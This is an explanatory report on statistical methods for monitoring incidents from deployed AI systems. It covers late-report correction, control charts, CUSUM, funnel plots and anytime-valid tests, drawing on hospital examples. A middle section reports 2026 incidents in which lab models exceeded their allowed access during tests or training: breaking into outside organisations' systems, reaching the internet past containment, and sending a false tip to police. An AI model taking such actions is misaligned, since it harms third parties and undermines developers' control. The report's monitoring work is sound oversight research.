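Developers who can't estimate the reporting probability may still be able to keep it steady. If one incident in four reaches them every quarter, a doubling in known incidents means the true number has doubled too, apart from chance. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures because a constant bias cancels out. A company that plans to add a report button could give it to a random half of its customers first, to measure how many reports the button itself adds.

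### Reports that arrive late

A chart of incidents by the month they happened nearly always shows fewer in the latest months, because some reports about those months haven't arrived. Epidemiologists correct for this by *nowcasting*, or estimating the present total from an incomplete count. To do the same, developers need the date of each incident and the date they heard of it. They take months old enough for almost all the reports to be in and work out what share arrived within one month, two months and so on. They then divide each recent month's count by the share that would normally have arrived by now.

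Suppose that 40 per cent of reports normally arrive by the end of the month of the incident, 70 per cent by the end of the next month, 90 per cent a month later and the rest a month after that. On 30 June the record might look like this:

| Month of incident | Reported so far | Share normally in by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| April | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| May | 14 | 70% | 20 |
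| June | 10 | 40% | 25 |

The raw counts halve between March and June, but judging by the corrected counts, June may have been slightly worse. The evidence for this is weak, because even if the shares are exactly right, ten reports are compatible with 12 to 46 incidents.

The correction goes badly wrong when people start reporting faster or slower. If a report button raises the share of reports that arrive in the first month from 40 to 80 per cent, 20 incidents in June would produce 16 reports by the end of the month. Dividing 16 by the old 40 per cent gives an estimate of 40 incidents, twice the true number. Estimating the delay from recent incidents alone doesn't solve this, because their slowest reports haven't arrived yet, which makes the delay look too short. Nowcasting also can't help with incidents that nobody will report, or with a month that has no reports yet, since zero divided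 by any share is zero.

Long delays are also a problem. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nowcasting to 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the driverless-car category of the AI Incident Database. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the curve they fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, because most reports came within weeks and a few came years later. The database held 565 reports on these incidents, so some of the longest delays may come from follow-up articles about incidents that were already public.

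Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months for late reports, because 95 per cent of the reports in their data had arrived within that time. But by their fitted curve, about 18 per cent would take longer than six months. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day, so a correction that suits one kind of incident would not suit another. Abraham and colleagues leave delays that change over time for future work.

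### A news database against an official record

Driverless cars let researchers check what a news-based record misses, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues wrote rules to sort each month into one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic, using the level of incidents and its recent trend. The phases are no evidence of any incident, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, a persistent problem without effective controls, a persistent problem with effective controls, and a problem that controls have made rare. They applied the rules separately to the news-based database and to the official collision reports.

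The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of 85 months. Chance alone would produce 9.7 per cent. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

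Sparse data explain part of the mismatch, but delay does not. In 46 of the 85 months the database had no incidents, and the rules put those months in the "no evidence" phase. The official record had at least one collision every month, so the two sources could not agree in those 46 months. In the other 39 months they agreed about a third of the time. Moving the news series by two months to allow for delay raised the correlation between the monthly counts only from 0.12 to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

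The two sources also covered different events. The database included Teslas under human supervision, cars outside California and an incident with the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. A low kappa was therefore likely from the start, and it does not measure the error rate of nowcasting. It does show that careful statistics on a news database can poorly reflect what an official record contains.

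After Cruise's robotaxis were suspended in October 2023, official reports of Cruise collisions fell to nearly zero, while the count based on news reports rose slightly because the suspension attracted coverage.

Abraham and colleagues then tried interpreting the incident reports using some knowledge of the industry. They excluded Teslas and used the incident locations to see where companies were operating. Waymo's first incident, in February 2016, marked the arrival of driverless cars in California. A Cruise incident in June 2022 showed that a second large fleet had joined Waymo's, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023 ended that expansion. The researchers say these three changes identify the period of greatest risk in the official data.

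They conclude that statistical models alone are inadequate for judging risk from such a database, but that experts who combine the models' output with what they know about deployment can make defensible judgements. The second claim has weaker support than the first, because the researchers who did the reading had also analysed the official record, and they didn't test whether separate panels would reach the same view.

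They also mostly estimated exposure, meaning how much the cars were driven. They assumed that a company rarely makes its cars more dangerous while operating in the same place, so they attributed any rise in incidents to more driving. That assumption may be reasonable for dating the growth of a fleet, but someone looking for degradation can't use it, because it assumes there is none.

### Separate trends for harm and use

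Mengesha and colleagues also rely on judgement, but they make analysts write it down at each step. An analysis begins with a *monitoring question* that names the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the timeframe. For the maintenance assistant, the question might be "Among requests for a torque setting that the assistant answers, how many answers are wrong per quarter?"

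Analysts then estimate total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Without one, they combine partial sources, and if there are none, they ask experts for a plausible range. When that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analysts abstain. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it identifies missing data that somebody could collect.

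Dividing harm by exposure gives a second trend, and the two together place the question in one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |

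A trajectory does not measure the scale of harm. Harm can be "mitigating" while the total grows, as it does in the paper's main example, which concerns how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support.

No direct count exists, so the researchers made an estimate from partial sources. They estimated the weekly US users of all chatbots and applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then used OpenAI's tests of its models on such conversations to set the share of bad responses at 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year.

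| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence. The researchers then allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, which gave weights of 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent for escalating. These weights are rough because they depend on error margins that are themselves rough judgements.

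The finding is less certain than it looks from three separate rows of numbers. Harm in each year is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of bad responses, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out when one row is divided by the other. The whole improvement from 60 to 33 per cent comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the researchers applied those results to every other company's chatbots. If those chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller. OpenAI's share of users was also shrinking, so the assumption matters more in 2025.

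Still, raw counts would have been far more misleading. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those records rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the later records each covered many conversations. That is at least a 5,000-fold increase, compared with a 1.7-fold increase in the fuller estimate.

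Deliberate misuse was harder to classify. Questions about cyberattacks and deepfake scams both proved unclassifiable because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI and most failed attacks go unreported.

### The 2026 incidents at AI laboratories

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had reached or acted on outside organisations' systems in ways the companies had not intended. Most of these incidents happened during tests or training, so they don't count as returns. But the companies and journalists published enough dates to show how discovering incidents late distorts a record.

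Many of those dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which lists events by the date they became public. More come from Anthropic's posts and other news reports. In the table, "by" marks the latest date on which the developer could have learned of an incident, and a dash means these accounts mention no halt.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Disclosed | Halted | Another after the restart? |
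|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, an AI company | Mid-July | By 21 July | 21 July | Some training; announced 18 August | Yes, on 20 September |
| Anthropic: access to three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | All cybersecurity evaluations, from 23 July | None reported |
| Anthropic: model under test by the UK AI Security Institute | July | By 4 August | 4 August | – | – |
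| Meta: access to another company | No date given | By 5 August | 5 August | – | – |
| Anthropic: access to a fourth organisation | January | August | 9 September | – | – |
| Google: access to three companies | May | By 18 September | 18 September | – | – |
| OpenAI: Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | By 24 September | 24 September | – | – |
| OpenAI: several US government websites | No date given | By 25 September | 25 September | – | – |
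| OpenAI: research model reaches the internet | 20 September | About 20 September | By 27 September | Training of the most capable models, for 11 days | None reported by 24 October |
| Suspected OpenAI agents: Canadian archives website | 28 May and 9 June | Link to OpenAI unconfirmed | 28 September | – | – |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 8 October | 9 October | Internet access in all internal evaluations | No restart reported |

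Disclosure dates give a misleading picture of when the incidents happened. Disclosures began in July and peaked in September, when six of the 11 entries became public, but only one of those six definitely happened in September. Anthropic's January incident has the earliest known date but comes fifth in the table, which is in order of disclosure. When OpenAI made its first disclosure on 21 July, at least six of the other ten entries had already happened or begun.

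By date of occurrence, one entry began in January, one in April, two in May, one in June, three in July and one in September, and two are undated. This looks more like a problem that had been going on all year. The apparent decline after July is no more reliable than the September peak, because the companies were still searching their records in October and had stopped some of the activities in which incidents occurred.

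Much of the delay arose because nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and according to ANI it found its first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything, so without the review those incidents might never have come to light.

However, the review missed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access. In August, the company found the January incident in that set, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. By October, it had extended the review to tests that deliberately used real websites. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) describes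 the lesser incidents this turned up, including the false police tip. So Anthropic has more entries in the table partly because it searched more and published what it found.

Nowcasting would have failed here because an analyst in June 2026 would have had no disclosures to scale up, so the corrected estimate would have been zero. By September, one company's disclosure had prompted others to search, so delays from before July couldn't be used to predict later ones. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do in cyberattacks, suspected in July that other leading companies had incidents they hadn't detected or disclosed. The later announcements from Meta and Google fit that suspicion.

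Pauses in training also affect the record. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the second pause, which came after OpenAI had restarted the earlier training, to the incident of 20 September. Both incidents involved a model getting past limits on its internet access, but the public accounts describe different weaknesses, so there is no evidence that a failed repair let the same problem recur.

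OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and repairing flaws that its own tests had found. A lack of incidents during a pause does not show improvement, because no training is taking place. The weeks after a restart are more informative, provided that someone records how much training took place and keeps searching the logs as thoroughly as before.

Nobody can calculate an incident rate for these companies from what they have published. Anthropic's figures come closest to allowing it. Three incidents in 141,006 test runs would be about two per 100,000, while four in 481 million transcripts would be less than one per 100 million. The first figure is roughly 2,500 times the second, and neither is a real rate. The smaller search covered only runs in which the model might have reached the internet, and it missed some of those. The larger search included many kinds of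 work with little opportunity for such an incident, and because it included records of subagents, a single task could appear as several transcripts.

The other three companies' disclosures are even less informative. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), but that number comes without a count of the agents' runs. To compare the companies, an outsider would need to know how many runs of each kind each company carried out, how many it searched, and how serious an event had to be for the company to count it.

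## Deciding when a rise should raise an alarm

In the earlier two-quarter example, a company expected 8 returns and got 12. Chance alone produces 12 or more about 11 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of degradation. The company will also check again next quarter, or perhaps every week, and the more often it checks, the more often chance will produce a result like this.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

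A busier system might average 8 returns a week. An alarm set at 12 returns would then go off about six times a year even if nothing was wrong. The company could raise the threshold to 14, the lowest count that would occur by chance in fewer than 5 per cent of weeks. The chance of a false alarm would then be 3.4 per cent in a given week, but the chance of at least one over a year would be 84 per cent.

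The problem remains when each test reuses some of the earlier data. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied products built on language models, where a second model, the judge, scores the answers. Companies often check the judge by comparing its recent scores with human ones, repeating a test at the 5 per cent significance level whenever a new score arrives. In Li's experiments, this procedure raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing changed. In a separate set of 60 runs where the judge did change, 16 alarms came before the change.

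### What small counts can show

A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real rises. The table shows how often a one-sided 5 per cent test on a single period would detect a doubling of the return rate.

| Expected returns | Returns needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 8% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
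| 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% |
| 8 | 14 | 3.4% | 73% |
| 20 | 29 | 3.4% | 97% |

When only 2 returns are expected, the test misses almost four in five doublings of the return rate, so finding no significant rise in a small deployment is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

Part of the difficulty is that returns come in whole numbers. With 2 expected, an alarm set at 5 returns would have a 5.3 per cent chance of going off when the underlying rate had not risen. This is just over the limit, so the alarm has to be set at 6, where it detects only 21 per cent of doublings, compared with 37 per cent at 5. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, use a "mid-P-value", which counts only half the probability of the exact number observed. For 5 returns, this gives 3.5 per cent, which is low enough for an alarm. A company with small counts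 would benefit from adopting this rule, provided it does so before seeing the data.

### Charts of counts

A *control chart* plots the number of returns in each period alongside the expected number and a control limit. The limit is traditionally three standard deviations above the expected count, and for random, independent events the standard deviation is the square root of that count. With 8 expected returns, the limit is 8 + 3 × 2.83 = 16.5, so the alarm goes off at 17. Chance alone would cause this about once in 270 periods. With 2 expected returns, the alarm goes off at 7, which would happen by chance about once in 220 periods. If use varies from month to month, the limit has to be recalculated from each month's expected count.

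Count charts are easy to explain, and they suit systems with several returns in each period and organisations that want reports on a regular schedule. For example, the surgical collaborative in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* wanted quarterly monitoring so that doctors would not get reports too often.

The charts work poorly when counts are low. With two returns expected a month, three standard deviations below the average is a negative number, so even a month with no returns can't register as an improvement. If the rate doubled to four a month, the alarm would take nine months on average to go off.

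### Charts of the exposure between returns

For rarer events, developers can plot how many requests the system handled between returns. Hospitals use the same idea in the *g chart*, which shows the number of cases between events. Walberg and Brustad (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, chart the number of operations between serious surgical infections at a Norwegian hospital trust, partly to reveal clusters. Many records of AI incidents are just as sparse. In the driverless-car data that Abraham and colleagues took from a news-based database, 57 per cent of the 128 months had no incident, so a monthly chart would be mostly zeros.

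A g chart plots the gaps between incidents, so it can be updated after each incident rather than at the end of the month. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* describes a year of anaesthetic cases, 97.5 per cent of which met a quality standard. A g chart of the failures showed trends that a chart of percentages from the same data did not.

A single short gap is still weak evidence. If a system averages one return per 100,000 requests, a gap of less than about 5,000 requests has a 5 per cent chance. Doubling the rate raises that chance only to 10 per cent. Measuring the exposure over several returns works better. The chance that the next four returns all come within 137,000 requests is 5 per cent at the original rate and 29 per cent at the doubled rate.

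Long gaps can also show improvement, because a stretch of 300,000 requests without a return has only a 5 per cent chance at the original rate. But these charts depend heavily on accurate records. One duplicate ticket counted as a new return creates a gap of almost zero, and a late report can split a long gap in two.

### Adding up small excesses

A modest rise may never make any single month look alarming. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until together they become strong evidence. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the chart to allow for each patient's risk before surgery.

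The chart gives each result a score for how much better a chosen deterioration explains it than no change does. For monthly returns, the natural comparison is between the expected count *E* and twice that number. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, *O* returns are 2ᴼ × *e*⁻ᴱ times as probable with a doubled rate as with an unchanged one. The score is the logarithm of this number:

score = (0.693 × observed returns) − expected returns

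Each month, the developers go through four steps:

1. Calculate the expected returns from that month's exposure and case mix.
2. Multiply the observed returns by 0.693 and subtract the expected returns.
3. Add the result to last month's total, and replace a negative total with zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches the threshold.

Here is the calculation for a system with 2 expected returns a month and a threshold of 4.

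| Month | Observed returns | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.77 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | +1.47 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.77 | 3.01 |
| 7 | 6 | +2.16 | 5.17 |

The total crosses the threshold in month 7. The count chart would not have raised an alarm, because no month reached 7 returns. The total was last at zero in month 3, which suggests that the rise began around month 4, so the engineers can start looking there.

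Replacing negative totals with zero stops a good record from hiding a new problem. Without this rule, two years at the expected rate would bring the total down to about −15. If the rate then doubled, the total would take about two years to reach 4, instead of about six months with the rule.

The expected count should depend on how risky the work is. At the British heart surgery centre that Steiner and colleagues used as an example, the estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5 per cent for the lowest-risk patients to 86 per cent for the highest. The death of a lowest-risk patient added 0.67 to the total, while the death of a patient with a high risk score of 50 added only 0.26. A chart that didn't adjust for patient risk signalled that trainee surgeons were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had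 been getting the easier cases.

The choice of score also affects how quickly a chart detects a rise. A simpler chart adds up observed minus expected deaths. When Steiner and colleagues set both charts to the same average time between false alarms, their chart detected a doubling of the odds of death after an average of 215 patients, compared with 485 for the simpler one.

### Choosing the threshold

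Any CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so developers set its threshold according to how often they can tolerate one. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the average time until an alarm. It should be long if nothing has changed and short if the system has got worse. The table compares four possible rules for a system with 2 expected returns a month.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
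|---|---|---|
| 6 or more returns in a month | 5 years | 4.7 months |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 3 | 9.5 years | 4.6 months |
| 7 or more returns in a month | 18 years | 9 months |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 4 | 30 years | 6 months |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 3 is about as fast as the first rule and has half as many false alarms. However, the simple count can be quicker to detect sudden large jumps. If the rate rose fivefold to 10 a month, the rule of 7 or more would have an 87 per cent chance of raising an alarm in the first month. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4, starting from zero, would have a 67 per cent chance, because it would need 9 returns. A company can run both, though each adds its own false alarms.

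Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 triples the time between false alarms but adds about 1.4 months of detection delay. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies a CUSUM to networks of AI agents, likewise states that delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold.

A company can choose between thresholds of 3 and 4 by weighing false alarms against time spent running a degraded system without knowing it. If the return rate doubles once every five years on average, a threshold of 3 causes 0.07 more false alarms a year than a threshold of 4, but saves 0.28 months a year of undetected degradation. The lower threshold is therefore better if the company would rather investigate one false alarm than run the degraded system for about four months. Four months at the doubled rate would mean eight extra returns, so 3 looks better unless investigating a false alarm is very expensive.

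Steiner and colleagues set their limit at 4.5, which gave an average of about 9,600 patients, or nine years, between false alarms. The same limit may not suit another deployment, because a busier system would tend to produce more false alarms each year. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* therefore sets each hospital's limit by simulation, using a chosen probability of a false alarm and the hospital's own volume and mix of risks.

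Thresholds also need upkeep. Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations document how many false and missed alarms they will tolerate, record how many alerts prove false, and recalibrate their thresholds after major changes to the system. But recalibrating after every alarm could make a real deterioration look normal.

The expected counts must not depend on the outcome. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who adds subjective factors to patients' risk scores can always appear to do better than predicted. Similarly, a team that labels requests "complex" after they fail would raise its expected count and might never see an alarm.

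### Many systems at once

A threshold that rarely causes false alarms for one system can cause them often when applied to many. If a company charts 40 separate copies, and each has a false alarm every 30 years on average, the company will get one about every nine months.

A *funnel plot* compares many copies over the same period. Each copy is a point, with its expected returns on the horizontal axis and its ratio of observed to expected returns on the vertical axis. The limits are wide for small deployments and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If the upper limit is three standard deviations above a ratio of 1, it equals 1 + 3 ÷ √*E*, where *E* is the number of expected returns. That is 2.06 with 8 expected returns and 1.34 with 80, so a ratio of 1.5 would raise an alarm in the larger deployment but not in the smaller one. For very small counts, limits from the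 exact Poisson distribution are more accurate.

A point can fall outside the limits by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95 per cent limits, where 8.4 would be expected by chance alone. Three fell outside the 99.8 per cent limits, where fewer than one would be expected. The stricter limits flag fewer trusts, with stronger evidence of a real change at each.

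When the expected count is very large, even trivial differences fall outside the limits. At 10,000 expected returns, three standard deviations is only 3 per cent of that count, and few case-mix adjustments are that accurate. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, from the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, describes how Spiegelhalter allowed for imperfect adjustment by using limits that stop narrowing at high volumes and run almost parallel.

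A funnel plot centred on the copies' current average will show no outliers if they all use the same model and a bad update harms them equally, so the company should also compare the combined total with a fixed baseline. Woodall and Steiner caution in *Debate* that gathering data over a long period for a funnel plot can delay the detection of a change, so developers can use the plot for periodic comparisons and continue to run a CUSUM for each copy.

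Companies with hundreds of deployments may prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose each of 200 deployments is expected to have 8 returns, but the return rate has doubled in 10 of them. An alarm set at 14 returns would detect about 7 of those 10, but it would also go off for 6 or 7 of the other 190, so nearly half of the alarms would be false.

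The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* makes the threshold depend on how many strong results there are. The company ranks the deployments' *p*-values from smallest to largest. To keep the false discovery rate to 10 per cent among 200 deployments, it compares the smallest with 0.0005, the second with 0.001, the third with 0.0015, and so on. It then finds the last *p*-value at or below its limit and investigates that deployment and all those ranked before it. If the smallest four are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0014 and 0.006, and no later one meets its limit, it investigates the first three deployments.

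This procedure needs all the results at once. For monitors that keep producing new results, Dolin and colleagues point to methods such as SAFFRON, which control the false discovery rate as tests arrive.

### Clustered and severe incidents

The probabilities so far assume that returns are independent. Overdispersion makes false alarms more common than these probabilities suggest. For example, suppose returns always come in pairs and a system has 8 expected returns, or 4 pairs. The chance of 12 or more returns rises from 11 to 21 per cent, and the chance of 14 or more rises from 3.4 to 11 per cent.

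One solution is to count clusters instead of returns. Another is to widen the limits by the square root of the overdispersion, as in the quasi-Poisson correction. For a CUSUM, developers can divide each score by the overdispersion. If the monthly counts in the worked example had twice the variance of random counts, the total in month 7 would be 2.6 instead of 5.17 and would not reach the threshold. However, a cluster may be the first sign of a bad update, so someone should check what its incidents have in common.

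Severe incidents need a different rule. In a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling, each return adds at most 0.693 to the running total, so a chart with a threshold of 4 needs at least six returns to raise an alarm. If it tracked only injuries, six people would have to be hurt first. Even after a million requests without an injury, the true rate could be as high as three per million, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval.

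A single severe incident shows that a hazard exists, even if it gives almost no information about whether the rate has risen. If the next incident could kill someone, it makes no sense to wait for statistical proof. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, starting with extra logging and going up to pausing the system, asking a person to confirm an action, blocking the action or isolating the system. For the maintenance assistant, one injury from a wrong torque setting could be enough to suspend torque advice until engineers have investigated, while answers in the wrong format can wait for the monthly chart.

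### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Some tests let developers check the data as often as they like. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one whose probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. This is a stronger guarantee than a long average time between false alarms.

Developers can build such a test as a series of fair bets. They start with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiply it each month by 2ᴼ × *e*⁻ᴱ, the same ratio as in the CUSUM. If the return rate hasn't changed, the stake stays at 1 on average, and by *Ville's inequality* its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent, however long the monitoring continues.

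In the seven-month example, the stake falls to 0.32 after month 3, recovers to 6.4 in month 6 and reaches 56 in month 7. This test and the CUSUM raise the alarm in the same month because the rise came early. After two years at the expected rate, the stake would typically have shrunk to less than a millionth, and a doubling of the rate would then take almost two more years to detect.

*E-detectors* avoid this delay by starting a new bet at every step and combining the bets. In exchange, they control the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one. Companies also restart monitoring after each alarm, and the average time to the first false alarm doesn't measure how often later ones occur. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) proposes limiting the expected number of false alarms per unit of time. With a limit of one per 60 months, the third false alarm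 would come after at least 180 months on average.

Li used the betting approach to tell whether the product or the judge had changed. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The product can't affect those answers, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge to another version of the model, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. A conventional detector with a carefully set false-alarm rate detected only 8 per cent of such changes. A company that uses a language model to find incidents in its logs could guard its return rate against the same problem by having the model regularly sort the same set of old cases.

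The guarantee depends on assumptions that real data may not meet. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used such a monitor to control a filter that corrects forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather, among other things. The monitor assumes that its scores are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On the real data, all 135 runs raised one, whereas a valid 5 per cent monitor would average at most about 7 alarms.

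Some of those alarms may have been correct, because Han and Qu hadn't altered the real data but didn't claim that the data were stable over time. When they fed the whole system artificial data with no drift, the monitor still raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The problem was therefore in the scores that the system itself produced, although Han and Qu couldn't tell from this test which part of the process was responsible.

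The automatic response then did more damage than the false alarms themselves. Each alarm made the filter adapt more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, its error rose to 12 times that of the same filter without the monitor.

Returns could break the same assumption, since repairs change the system and customers may report problems in waves. Before relying on a threshold, developers should run the monitor on records from a period they believe was stable and count the alarms. An alarm should lead engineers to investigate, rather than trigger an automatic rollback that could bring back an old fault.

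### The argument over clinical AI

The case for formal tests is strongest where errors can injure people. Dolin and colleagues argued in 2025 that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for clinical AI. They cite a review that found only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They write that existing checks are often manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a decline in a tool's performance.

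One alternative is to test first for a change in the data and then for a drop in performance, with error rates chosen in advance. This lets another team repeat the analysis and lets a regulator see what risk of false or missed alarms the hospital accepted.

Dolin and colleagues consider three rival approaches. A model that keeps learning can adapt quickly, but it needs frequent correct answers and may adapt to noise, and its constant changes make failures hard to trace. Bayesian change-point detection calculates the probability of a change, but it depends on prior beliefs that hospitals can rarely estimate well. Methods based on exchangeability need fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but patients' records are often related across time and within hospitals, which can violate exchangeability. Han and Qu's results a year later support this last criticism.

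The same criticism applies to Dolin and colleagues' own proposal, which assumes that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, and are therefore exchangeable. They acknowledge this limit and leave generative AI for future work. They base their claim that hypothesis testing is the most robust foundation on a comparison of the methods' properties, not on a trial in which hospitals used the methods side by side.

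A test that limits false alarms to 5 per cent may still miss most declines when there are few labelled cases, as the test with 2 expected returns does. A hospital should therefore state the smallest decline it needs to detect and the test's chance of detecting it, alongside the false-alarm rate.

Abraham and colleagues' view that experts should make the final judgement is a more basic objection to automatic triggers. This view makes sense for sparse public records with unknown exposure. But a hospital or developer with its own logs has much better data, and a fixed threshold prevents it from explaining away every bad month. It can require experts to look whenever the threshold is crossed and leave them to judge what the rise means.

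## Finding the cause and checking that the repair held

When returns cross the threshold, someone has to work out why. The records are a good place to start, because a mistake there is quicker to check for than a fault in the model or the prompt, and changing a system that works could make it worse.

Hospitals with high death rates also have to choose which possible cause to check first. *The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* describes a pyramid, which it credits to Lilford and colleagues, of five reasons why results differ by more than chance. Data problems are at the base because they supposedly cause most of the variation. Above them are case mix, structure, the process of care and, at the top, individual staff. No comparable ranking seems to exist for AI systems, so the main reason to use a similar order is that the first checks take little effort.

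For an AI system, investigators can check in turn:

1. the data, and how incidents reach the developers;
2. the amount of use and the case mix;
3. changes in the inputs, model, prompt, tools or suppliers;
4. earlier repairs, which may have failed or created a new fault.

If the next failure could injure someone, the company should restrict the system first and investigate afterwards.

### Data, use and case mix

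The observed-to-expected ratio can rise because returns have increased or because the expected number has fallen. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, studied an English hospital trust whose death ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately for the trust's two hospitals. Observed deaths were fairly stable, but expected deaths had fallen, especially at the hospital whose ratio rose more.

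Staff were recording fewer diagnoses for each admission, and the risk model used those diagnoses to estimate a patient's chance of dying. Expected deaths would also fall if patients were less ill, but their average age and the share of emergencies had hardly changed, and patients at that hospital were staying longer. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that the drop in recorded diagnoses explained part of the rise, though they couldn't say how much. The trust's own review of patients' notes found no significant concerns about care. A developer would get the same false alarm if the software that labels requests stopped recognising some of the complex ones.

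Suppose the maintenance assistant has 24 returns in a quarter when 12 were expected. The investigators find that three of the 24 are duplicates, and that a logging fault left out two weeks of requests from a large customer. Removing the duplicates leaves 21 returns, and adding the missing requests raises the expected number to 14, so the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5. The investigators also compare the latest audit with the previous one to see whether a larger share of incidents is now reaching them.

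Next the investigators split the returns by kind of work. Questions about torque settings account for 11 returns, when 4 were expected, and all other work accounts for 10, as expected. Chance alone would produce 11 or more torque returns about 0.3 per cent of the time. If a blind rating shows that the new torque questions are no harder than the old ones, the investigators should look for a change that affects torque questions in particular.

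### What changed, and for whom

A dated list of changes helps only if it includes the ones that nobody expected to matter. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping faults made some of its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The first fault sent about 0.8 per cent of one model's requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a change to how the company spread requests across its servers began to increase that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Complaints spiked the same day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with this routine change.

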